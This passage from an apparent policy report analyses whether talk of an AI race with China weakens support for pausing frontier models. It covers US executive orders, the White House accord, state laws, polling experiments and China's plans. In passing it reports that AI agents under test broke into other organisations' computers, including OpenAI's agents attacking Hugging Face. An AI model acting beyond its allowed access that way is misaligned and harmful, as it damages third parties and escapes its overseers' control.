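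The companies' silence about China elsewhere is only weak evidence that it played no part, because managers who feared Chinese competitors might have cut a pause short without saying so. But they had the same reason to fear competitors in California, who were closer, and the Chinese threat seems to explain nothing about a two-week pause that the domestic one would not.

### Competition at home, lawsuits and the stock market

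Domestic competition can also make companies more careful. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, other companies become much more interested in that practice. Amodei is describing his own influence, but at least one case of imitation is visible. After Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same.

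Competition seems to have limited what evaluators could see. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators with full access could check whether a paused training run had stopped and what the staff were doing instead. Without such evaluators, outsiders mostly have to trust a company's description of its pause.

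Legal risk probably mattered as well. Several of these incidents were break-ins, and the victims could sue. thezvi quotes Amodei as arguing that AI companies should be responsible for the harm they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". A company that kept training the same way after its agents had hacked somebody would find it hard to prove reasonable care in court. The companies' public explanations are about safety, but a company worried about lawsuits would give the same explanations, so readers cannot use them to distinguish the two motives.

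Anthropic in particular may have been motivated by its stock market listing, since telling investors that a product is almost too powerful to release also advertises it. Its shares began trading on 19 November, in an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people read Amodei's September call for a slowdown, though he takes the call at face value.

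That explanation fits the September essay better than the November delay. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after the shares began trading, too late to help sell them in the offering. Amodei called the delays costly, and Scripps News describes pressure to satisfy Wall Street while keeping the company's safety values. The company's value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion by the time of the Scripps report, but AI shares in general were falling, so the drop is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic may still have preferred to announce bad commercial news after the offering.

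Anthropic also had a political reason to wait. Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants Congress to adopt. Those principles go further than the White House accord that Anthropic and other companies had signed. A developer that asks for a law against moving too fast is more convincing if it has already slowed down. The delay is also directly useful for safety. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computers that better protect its model weights from theft. This protection may also help preserve the American lead, because it would make the model harder for a foreign competitor to steal.

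### The employees' letter

The employees' open letter that Fist and Khan cite, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026. As they describe it, the letter asked for government support in preparing, so that a slowdown would be possible if it became necessary.

The employees had good reason to ask the government as well as their own managers, because a company that stops training cannot make its competitors stop, or easily check that they have. It might help to have ways for inspectors to confirm how much computing power a company is using for training without learning its trade secrets. Such methods would help with American companies first, and later with Chinese ones if the two governments ever agreed to limits.

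Anthropic reached a similar conclusion when it dropped its promise to pause. It recommends that third parties decide which frontier developers must show that their models are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. If governments do this through national laws, Anthropic wants countries to try to harmonise their standards, so that developers in the strictest country are not at a disadvantage. An American law could cover the competitors that Anthropic had most reason to worry about in February without waiting for countries to harmonise their standards.

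## How Washington answered the calls to slow down

Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, and President Trump rejected the call the next day. Reporters at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way". According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, he accepted the need for some regulation without giving specifics and expected that winning the competition would help with the risks.

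House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wanted "some guardrails" but warned that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted Congress to act immediately so that development could slow down. Neither proposed a specific rule.

Trump's language hardened over the next two weeks. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that on 14 September, in a live phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang at a conference, he called the fears about AI "a hoax". On 26 September, just after his summit with Xi Jinping, he said the country would not slow down. He said people who wanted it to were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). He also said he would rather not combine efforts with China, although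 the White House had announced the day before a channel between the two governments for AI incidents.

Reports differ on what Trump opposed when he addressed Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Hürriyet Daily News (2026), carrying an AFP report, quotes him as rejecting "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard, carrying a Bloomberg report, has "any form of robust regulation". "Globalist" would cover only international rules, but "robust" would also cover a strict American law. His record fits either wording. His Commerce Department had announced its rule on rented chips four days earlier, so he was willing to regulate American companies to protect the country's lead.

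In an interview published on 3 October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and told the industry to police itself, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. His argument for leaving safety to the companies does not depend on whether the US or China is ahead.

### Ahead or behind, the same conclusion

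In July, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top of a coding leaderboard, David Sacks argued that the United States could not afford to slow AI development with excessive regulation, NDTV reported. By September, Trump was arguing against a slowdown on the grounds that America was so far ahead. The two arguments came from different people, and Sacks was reacting to one impressive result, so they don't simply contradict each other. But it is unclear what ranking would have led either man to accept a delay.

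If a ranking put the United States behind China, officials would presumably say it had to catch up. If the two were level, they would say a delay would hand China the lead. If the United States were a few months ahead, they would say China was too close, and if it were far ahead, they would say a delay would waste the advantage. On this reasoning, no ranking, however accurate, could support waiting.

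A ranking could matter if officials said how large a lead would be enough, but Qian complains that nobody does. Trump seems to have ruled out any such threshold in May, when he told reporters that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls off AI executive order* (2026)). By that standard, even a slight reduction in the lead is a reason to reject a measure.

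Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has given the most careful defence of staying ahead. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (Hindustan Times, *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*). He argued that coming second increases the risks from adversaries, including ones nobody has identified yet, and that being first makes them easier to deal with.

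The risk of hacking gives this argument force. An American company that builds the first model able to break into power stations can show the operators what the model does and help them repair the weaknesses. If a hostile government has such a model first, the operators may learn of the weaknesses from an attack. Officials also can't be sure how large the American lead is, so they have a reason not to use it up by slowing down.

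However, Clayton's argument is much weaker for a model that acts outside its instructions, because the country that builds such a model first also faces the danger first, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Even for hacking, a lead helps only if somebody uses the time to find and fix weaknesses before the model, or a copy of it, becomes widely available. Clayton's reasoning therefore supports both keeping a lead and using some of that time for testing.

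Officials can also say they have not forbidden anyone to slow down. On 13 September Sacks wrote that he would support a company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening, but told companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they face huge product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, which gives them a reason to be careful even without a new law.

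This is a reasonable answer to a company that wants to delay one model. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument about China, because a slowdown sets the United States back by the same number of months whether companies choose it or Congress requires it. If Sacks would accept a voluntary slowdown by the leading companies, his main objection to a compulsory one of the same length must be something other than China. He also said that Amodei's proposals looked like "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer competitors. That risk is real, but it depends on how Congress writes the rules, not on how far behind China is.

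### The Action Plan and the order against state laws

The administration had made winning the race its official aim long before Amodei's essay. In July 2025 it published America's AI Action Plan, which proposed more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. At the launch, Trump said America had started the AI race and was "going to win it", according to CIO Dive. Garekar describes the plan as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny.

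In December 2025 Trump applied the same reasoning to the states in an executive order: "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Federal Register, 2025). The order refers to a race with "adversaries" but never names China. Trump also made three specific complaints about state laws, none of which depends on competition from other countries: that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups; that some laws make developers build ideological bias into their models; and that some regulate business outside the state.

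An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal statute that would override conflicting state laws. The draft had to exempt state rules on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, and the states' own use of AI. The exemptions did not include laws on the safety of frontier models.

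According to Pillsbury, the Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The law applies, for example, when software helps decide who gets a job or a loan. It has little to do with how soon a company may release a frontier model.

### The testing order that Trump postponed and then signed

By spring 2026 the administration was considering a review of the most capable models before release. Anthropic's Mythos had worried banks because it could find weaknesses in software, and in April Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. Officials then drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to their models.

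One draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days for testing AI models before public release, while some companies preferred a period such as 14 days (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*). The National Security Agency (NSA) would have run classified evaluations, and security testers in industries such as finance and healthcare would also have had access to the models (CyberScoop, *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*).

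Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He said the order could have been "a blocker" and that America was leading China and everybody else. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

Protecting the lead over China was a weak reason to stop this order. Companies could decline to take part in the review. A 90-day wait before release could have cost them revenue they would otherwise spend on chips, but a release delay alone barely reduces the technical lead. Trump had better grounds to worry that a voluntary review might later become compulsory.

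Trump signed a narrower version of the order on 2 June. It cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, counts the 30 days back from the date when a company plans to give the model to other trusted partners. The public may therefore have to wait longer, although a company could avoid any delay if the review took place while it finished its own tests.

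The order also narrowly defines which models the government should see. The NSA's director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not qualify. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but ten days later Trump's Commerce Department used export law to demand a licence for Anthropic's two newest models.

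Outsiders cannot judge how well the voluntary system works. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the system by the 1 August deadline but refused to disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would begin to use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that it was still secret. Officials have good reason to hide test questions about hacking, but they could publish how long reviews take and what happens when a model fails.

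The administration also circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering companies that build the most advanced models. Such an organisation is a private body that sets and enforces rules for its own industry, like the one American stockbrokers have. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the draft had stalled.

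### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump brought the heads of leading AI companies to the White House. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. He signed an executive order the same day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump told the executives that America had "a very big lead" and would keep it.

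The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. It had few public deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies to discuss carrying it out. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will stop its models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

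These commitments address what went wrong over the summer, when models under test broke into other organisations' computers. A good auditor might persuade a board to hold a model back, but if the board refused, the accord would give nobody else the power to stop the release. Because the audit can stay private, customers and investors might never hear about the disagreement.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Clayton chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, is one of the vice chairs, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) and Hindustan Times. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due about 1 February 2027, but the administration can extend the group's work.

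At its first meeting, in mid-October, the group asked the president's council of science advisers to study three kinds of risk: attacks on computers and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, describes the group's task as containing AI while keeping America ahead. Clayton said the president had instructed him to make sure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that the American people's interests came first.

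The group could still recommend a delay under these instructions, but it would have to show that America could wait and still lead. It is less likely to recommend one because it plans to rely mainly on the industry to manage risk, according to officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Sacks, who co-chairs the council studying the risks, had already argued that America must not slow down.

### State laws that could hold back a model

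States have passed their own AI laws without waiting for Washington. Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed a series of laws on frontier models. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) also lists Illinois, Colorado and Texas among the states whose laws set the standard AI companies must meet.

California's main frontier law, Senate Bill 53, dates from September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a safety report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. No state official has to approve the model. A company's own plan could still cause a delay, because a company that had promised to hold back a model until certain safeguards were ready could be fined for releasing it early. The possible fine makes existing promises harder to break, but it also gives companies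 a reason to promise less.

New York's legislature originally went further. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have kept a model off the market for as long as the risk lasted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, shortly after Trump's order against state AI laws, but only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on disclosure and incident reporting.

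Publishing a report takes far less time than the 90-day review that Trump rejected, so the fear of losing to China is a poor argument against either law. The original New York ban would have been harder to defend against that argument, since nobody could have predicted how long a delay might last.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What a developer must do | Who could hold a model back |
|---|---|---|---|
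| Trump's order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Give the government up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get the model | The company |
| Commerce's letter of 12 June 2026 | Lifted on 30 June, but Commerce can reimpose it | Get a licence before any foreigner uses the model | Commerce, for foreign users |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | Set up internal controls and hire an outside auditor | The company |
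| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety plan, follow it, and report on each new model | The company, which risks a fine if it breaks its own plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Mainly disclose safety practices and report incidents | The company |

### What the midterms have changed so far

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 3 November elections. They flipped at least seven Republican seats in the Senate and more than two dozen in the House (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The new Congress meets in January 2027, so the result has not yet changed any federal AI law.

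House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. For now the companies can refuse, but from January the Democrats will be able to subpoena documents and testimony. Regular reporting could show whether the companies' voluntary controls are working, which the White House's secret framework does not.

Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards, mandatory incident reports and independent audits before release. Under such a law, an auditor's findings could keep a model off the market, which neither the accord nor the June order allows. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, has drafted a bill that would let people sue developers when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person. That could also delay releases,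 because a company facing large claims would have more reason to test first.

Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, thinks Congress will pass a strong law in the first few months of 2027 that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The morning after the election, he estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block them, so with 56 seats Democrats would need only four Republican votes.

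Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. On Hashim's figures, Democrats would need the support of 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim hopes that the defeat, and softer opposition from AI companies, will persuade Trump to sign. National Law Review expects gridlock to remain a real possibility, partly because Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. In his speech in Shenzhen two weeks after the election, Trump gave no sign that he had changed his mind.

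Local votes on data centres may slow American AI sooner than any safety law. Voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres, and Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned American capacity. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Even so, a long shortage of data centres would reduce America's advantage in computing power, while a short wait before releasing a model would barely affect it.

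The election also makes Congress less likely to override the states' AI laws, because most Democrats want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. The administration can still challenge those laws in court. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which will coordinate its civil lawsuits over AI and take over the work of the AI task force it set up in January (Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

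## Evidence on whether talk of a race makes people less willing to wait

People who oppose slowing AI down often talk about a race with China, but that does not show that the talk changed their minds. They may have opposed a slowdown already and found China a convenient argument. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, does not address this possibility when it writes that race rhetoric has produced "a near total block for meaningful federal legislation", although many Republicans disliked regulating business long before anyone mentioned an AI race.

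Speeches, hearings and polls are enough to show that race talk and opposition to delay go together, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* gives many examples. The AI Now Institute describes industry using the China argument against antitrust and privacy rules, which suggests that some companies choose the policy first and the argument afterwards. To show that race talk causes the opposition, a researcher must compare groups that differ only in whether they heard it, and the most reliable way to form such groups is to decide at random who hears it.

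The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China highly important. About half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. Worry about China may have made Republicans more tolerant of fast development, or loyalty to a president who rejects a slowdown may have produced both opinions.

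Theory cannot settle the question either. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety. The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports their argument, but it assumes rational behaviour and does not measure what real people do.

### Experiments on rivalry and AI

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given some Americans a text about competition with China, given others none, and then asked both groups about AI regulation, safety testing or a pause. The nearest is older. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included it in a 2019 survey report, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the design. Every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, while the others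 read one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

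Respondents then judged two statements. The first was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The second was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

The article about staying ahead barely changed answers. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the Hawking article, which gave much the same warning, had little effect. Musk may have been more persuasive, or the result may be due to chance, since three articles and two statements allowed six comparisons.

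The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment tested the effect of urging people to win a race they had already heard about. The first article's small effect therefore does not show that race talk is harmless. Neither statement mentioned a delay, though the one on cooperation comes closest, since it involves accepting a loss of advantage in return for safety.

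A poll that asked the same people the same question twice found a larger change. For America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), pollsters interviewed 2,000 registered voters in May 2024 in partnership with Gingrich360, a company linked to the former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. At first, 66% wanted policies that limited AI development and 19% wanted Americans to develop it "as quickly as possible". The pollsters then told them that slowing down could lead to "China and the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader", and asked whether that or rapid development at home was the greater risk to Americans' safety. They also asked whether voters trusted the party to keep an international agreement. When they repeated the first question, support for limits fell to 50% and support for speed rose to 33%.

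This poll had no control group, so some people may have changed their answers because they guessed why the pollsters were asking again. The differences between age groups suggest that China mattered too. Among baby boomers and older voters, support for limits fell from 73% to 52%. Among Generation Z, the youngest voters, it fell only from 55% to 53%, and they were also the least likely to see Chinese leadership as the greater risk. Repetition alone should have affected both groups, although the Generation Z sample was small. America's New Majority Project advises readers that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions", which is a fair description, since half of voters still favoured limits.

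The best randomised evidence that rivalry makes people give up a protection comes from China. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded some Chinese internet users of AI competition with the United States, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made them more willing to share personal data with private companies. Men and university graduates responded most, and the researchers think nationalism is probably why. Americans who read about competition with China might likewise accept weaker safety rules, but sharing one's own data is a different choice from letting a company release a risky model.

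A short text can also change what Americans think about AI regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages reduced support for regulation. Because these messages were about benefits rather than rivals, the study didn't measure the effect of talk of a race, but it makes such an effect more plausible.

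### What polls find when they mention China

Many surveys ask Americans to choose between caution and speed, and the wording makes a large difference to the results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which the reason given for speed was staying ahead of countries like China. *Americans to business* (Axios, 2025) describes a question that didn't mention China. A June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, offered a choice between safety restrictions and outpacing China, according to Time.

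| Poll | Cautious answer | Answer favouring speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | Create AI slowly and get it right first time | Develop it quickly, even with mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Balara, December 2025 | A careful approach, to manage risks | Rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Time, June 2024 | Safety restrictions | Outpacing China | 50% to 23% |
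| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | Rapid American development is the greater risk | China becoming world leader is the greater risk | 36% to 43% |

The Fox News and Gingrich questions both mention China, but the cautious answer won four to one on the first and narrowly lost on the second. Fox presented China as a reason to hurry and set it against risks to the United States. The Gingrich poll named the Communist Party, presented Chinese leadership in AI as a danger in itself and suggested that slowing down could bring it about. The questions also measure different things, since people can fear China more and still want limits at home. Many evidently did, because the same voters had favoured limits by 66% to 19% a few minutes earlier.

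Wording also matters when pollsters ask only how important it is to lead. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 43% called American leadership extremely or very important. Most of this difference may come from the cutoff each organisation used. If RAND had counted only scores of 9 and 10, its figure would have been about 45%. Neither question covered what people would give up to lead.

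When pollsters ask people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China, most choose safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans supported regulation even then than opposed it. This wording is the most relevant to a safety delay because respondents had to accept the opponents' main claim, that regulation might lose America its lead.

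Gallup found that 79% of Americans think it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but that Americans also prefer to keep safety rules even if development slows. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, most said America must develop AI faster than China and also wanted development to slow down. Both are possible if America gives up part of its lead or if China slows down too.

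Some people seem to prefer the second option. The research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026 and recorded their reactions. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), found that some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself. They saw this as a reason not to wait alone, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. They may not get such an agreement, since 74% of voters in the Gingrich poll did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep one.

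Years of talk about a race with China have not persuaded most Americans to put speed first, but the polls cannot show how many would favour caution if they had never heard such talk. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of seven countries, finds support for regulation highest in China, Britain and the United States, a group that includes both supposed racers. This is only weak evidence that race talk has a limited effect, because those three countries differ from the other four in many other ways.

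### An experiment with officials and scientists

Public opinion may matter less than the views of the few people who decide. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how mentioning China affects such people's judgments, though not on AI policy. They asked 1,249 current and former American officials, think-tank staff and international relations scholars to judge a hypothetical, unclassified research proposal that had passed scientific review and fell outside export controls. The survey randomly placed the American scientists' partners in either Germany or China.

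Of the participants, 68% would have funded the project without extra conditions if the partners were German, compared with 28% if they were Chinese. Most of the difference came from people who wanted safeguards, such as a guarantee that the partners had no military ties. Outright refusals rose from 2% to 13%. A second experiment with 7,154 scientists in the United States found a smaller gap, 48% compared with 30%.

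The name of a country can therefore change how professionals judge identical work. In this experiment it made them more cautious, but it is unclear whether such caution would lead someone to support or oppose a safety delay. An official who distrusts China might demand better protection for a model's weights before release, or might insist on releasing the model at once to stay ahead. The experiment also presented China as a partner, not a competitor. Each person answered alone, without lobbyists, colleagues or consequences, whereas a real decision to hold back a model involves all three.

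Policy simulations, in which officials or experts act out a crisis, can recreate some of that pressure. They would test race framing only if the organisers used it with some groups and not others. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the players rushed because of the language or because the game rewarded winning.

As for developers, Anthropic's November delay shows that a company can believe in a contest with China and still wait.

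### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

Americans have misjudged a rival's strength before. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, a committee advising President Eisenhower warned that the Soviets would soon have a dangerous advantage in long-range missiles. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates than the CIA. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his campaigns.

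American reconnaissance satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Historians now put the number ready for use at about four, and the United States had been ahead all along.

Belief in a missile gap supported a great deal of spending. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to build Polaris missile submarines faster and expand production of land-based Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters the month before that there was no gap. America later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false estimates had helped start the build-up, but it continued after they were corrected, partly because the military and Congress also supported it and the Berlin crisis of 1961 added to that support. More accurate AI rankings might likewise change policy less than critics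 of race talk hope.

The Air Force also gained from claims of a large missile gap, much as some AI companies gain from fear of China, and in both cases secrecy kept the public from checking the claims. But the missile gap claims were wrong about which country was ahead, whereas public tests already put the United States ahead in AI and the dispute is over whether its lead is large enough. A missile count also stays accurate for longer than an AI ranking, which can change with the next release.

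The missile gap is also a poor example of people refusing to wait. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, and the pause lasted until the Soviets resumed in September 1961. American leaders therefore held back nuclear testing while many of them feared they were losing the missile race. However, the Soviets were holding back too, which is very different from one country delaying alone.

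### How strong the causal evidence is

There is suggestive but weak evidence that mentioning China can lower Americans' support for limits on AI. It comes from one poll without a control group, supported by experiments on other subjects. Nobody has shown how long the change lasts or whether it persists after people hear the opposing argument. In polls that mention both competition with China and the risks of AI, most people still choose caution.

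Officials matter more, but the evidence about them is even weaker. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". She knows the city well, but she doesn't name a decision that mentioning China changed. The best candidate is Trump's postponement of the AI testing order in May 2026. But the technology leaders who called him may have raised other objections, and the contest with China was just as intense when he signed the narrower version.

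A better experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could tell one group that independent tests put China far behind, tell a second that China is nearly level, and tell a third nothing about China. They could then ask all three whether a company should hold back a model for 90 days of testing. If two-thirds of people normally say yes, an experiment with about 1,450 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop. The texts could be modeled on those in *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, which used real statements about the Chinese threat from the Biden and Trump administrations.

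Such an experiment would also show whether the ranking itself affects people's willingness to wait. In the 2019 report, GovAI called for research on how opinion changes when people get accurate information about the two countries' abilities. At the time, Americans rated China's AI research slightly above their own, and in Gallup's later poll more of them thought the United States was falling behind (22%) than moving ahead (12%). If people who learned that America leads became more willing to wait, exaggerating China's progress would do measurable harm to safety. If their answers stayed the same, the dispute over how many months ahead America is would matter much less to public support for a delay.

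## What China is doing, and whether it would slow down too

The evidence is mixed on whether China wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass people. Those who call AI a race usually assume that China shares this goal with American companies. Beijing's plans mostly concern how widely people use AI, while several of the companies that train China's best models say they are trying to build AGI.

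### Official plans and company ambitions

In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan to use AI in science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The plan aimed for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. None of its dated targets was for human-level AI. In a joint statement published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), American and Chinese delegates treated AI Plus as the counterpart of Trump's AI Action Plan.

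Xi Jinping has taken a similar approach abroad. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026 he offered to help developing countries build up their AI, and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). Both offers would help spread Chinese models even if China doesn't have the best one.

Beijing may favour wide use of AI partly because Chinese companies lack the chips to lead in frontier models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that is working around its shortage of compute. If that shortage is the main reason Beijing favours wide use, its priorities could change once Chinese chips improve.

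Chinese leaders have also shown some interest in frontier AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, told officials to take the development of AGI seriously and guard against its risks. The Chinese phrase translated as "AGI" can also mean "general-purpose AI". *Çin'den ABD'li teknoloji devlerinin yapay zeka çağrısına sert analiz*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, says that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has called AI the main field of strategic competition between great powers.

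The companies are more direct about their aims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI and that he expected it within his lifetime. Alibaba's Eddie Wu went further in September 2025, telling the company's cloud conference that AGI was certain to arrive but was only a starting point, and that the final aim was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Such self-improvement is close to the process Dario Amodei wants to slow. Talk like this attracts investors and recruits in China, as it does in California. But Alibaba's plan to spend over $53 billion suggests that Wu is serious, though much of the money will go to data centres that also serve ordinary customers.

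The Cairo Review describes the companies behind China's best models as civilian, with few or no military links. The military can still use what they build. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than an enemy.

The idea of a single race describes Alibaba and DeepSeek better than the Chinese government. A government that mainly wants factories and hospitals to use AI would give up less by limiting frontier models than one trying to reach AGI first. Beijing would still have to restrain companies with larger ambitions, but it has more power over them than Washington has over OpenAI.

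### How China reads the American debate

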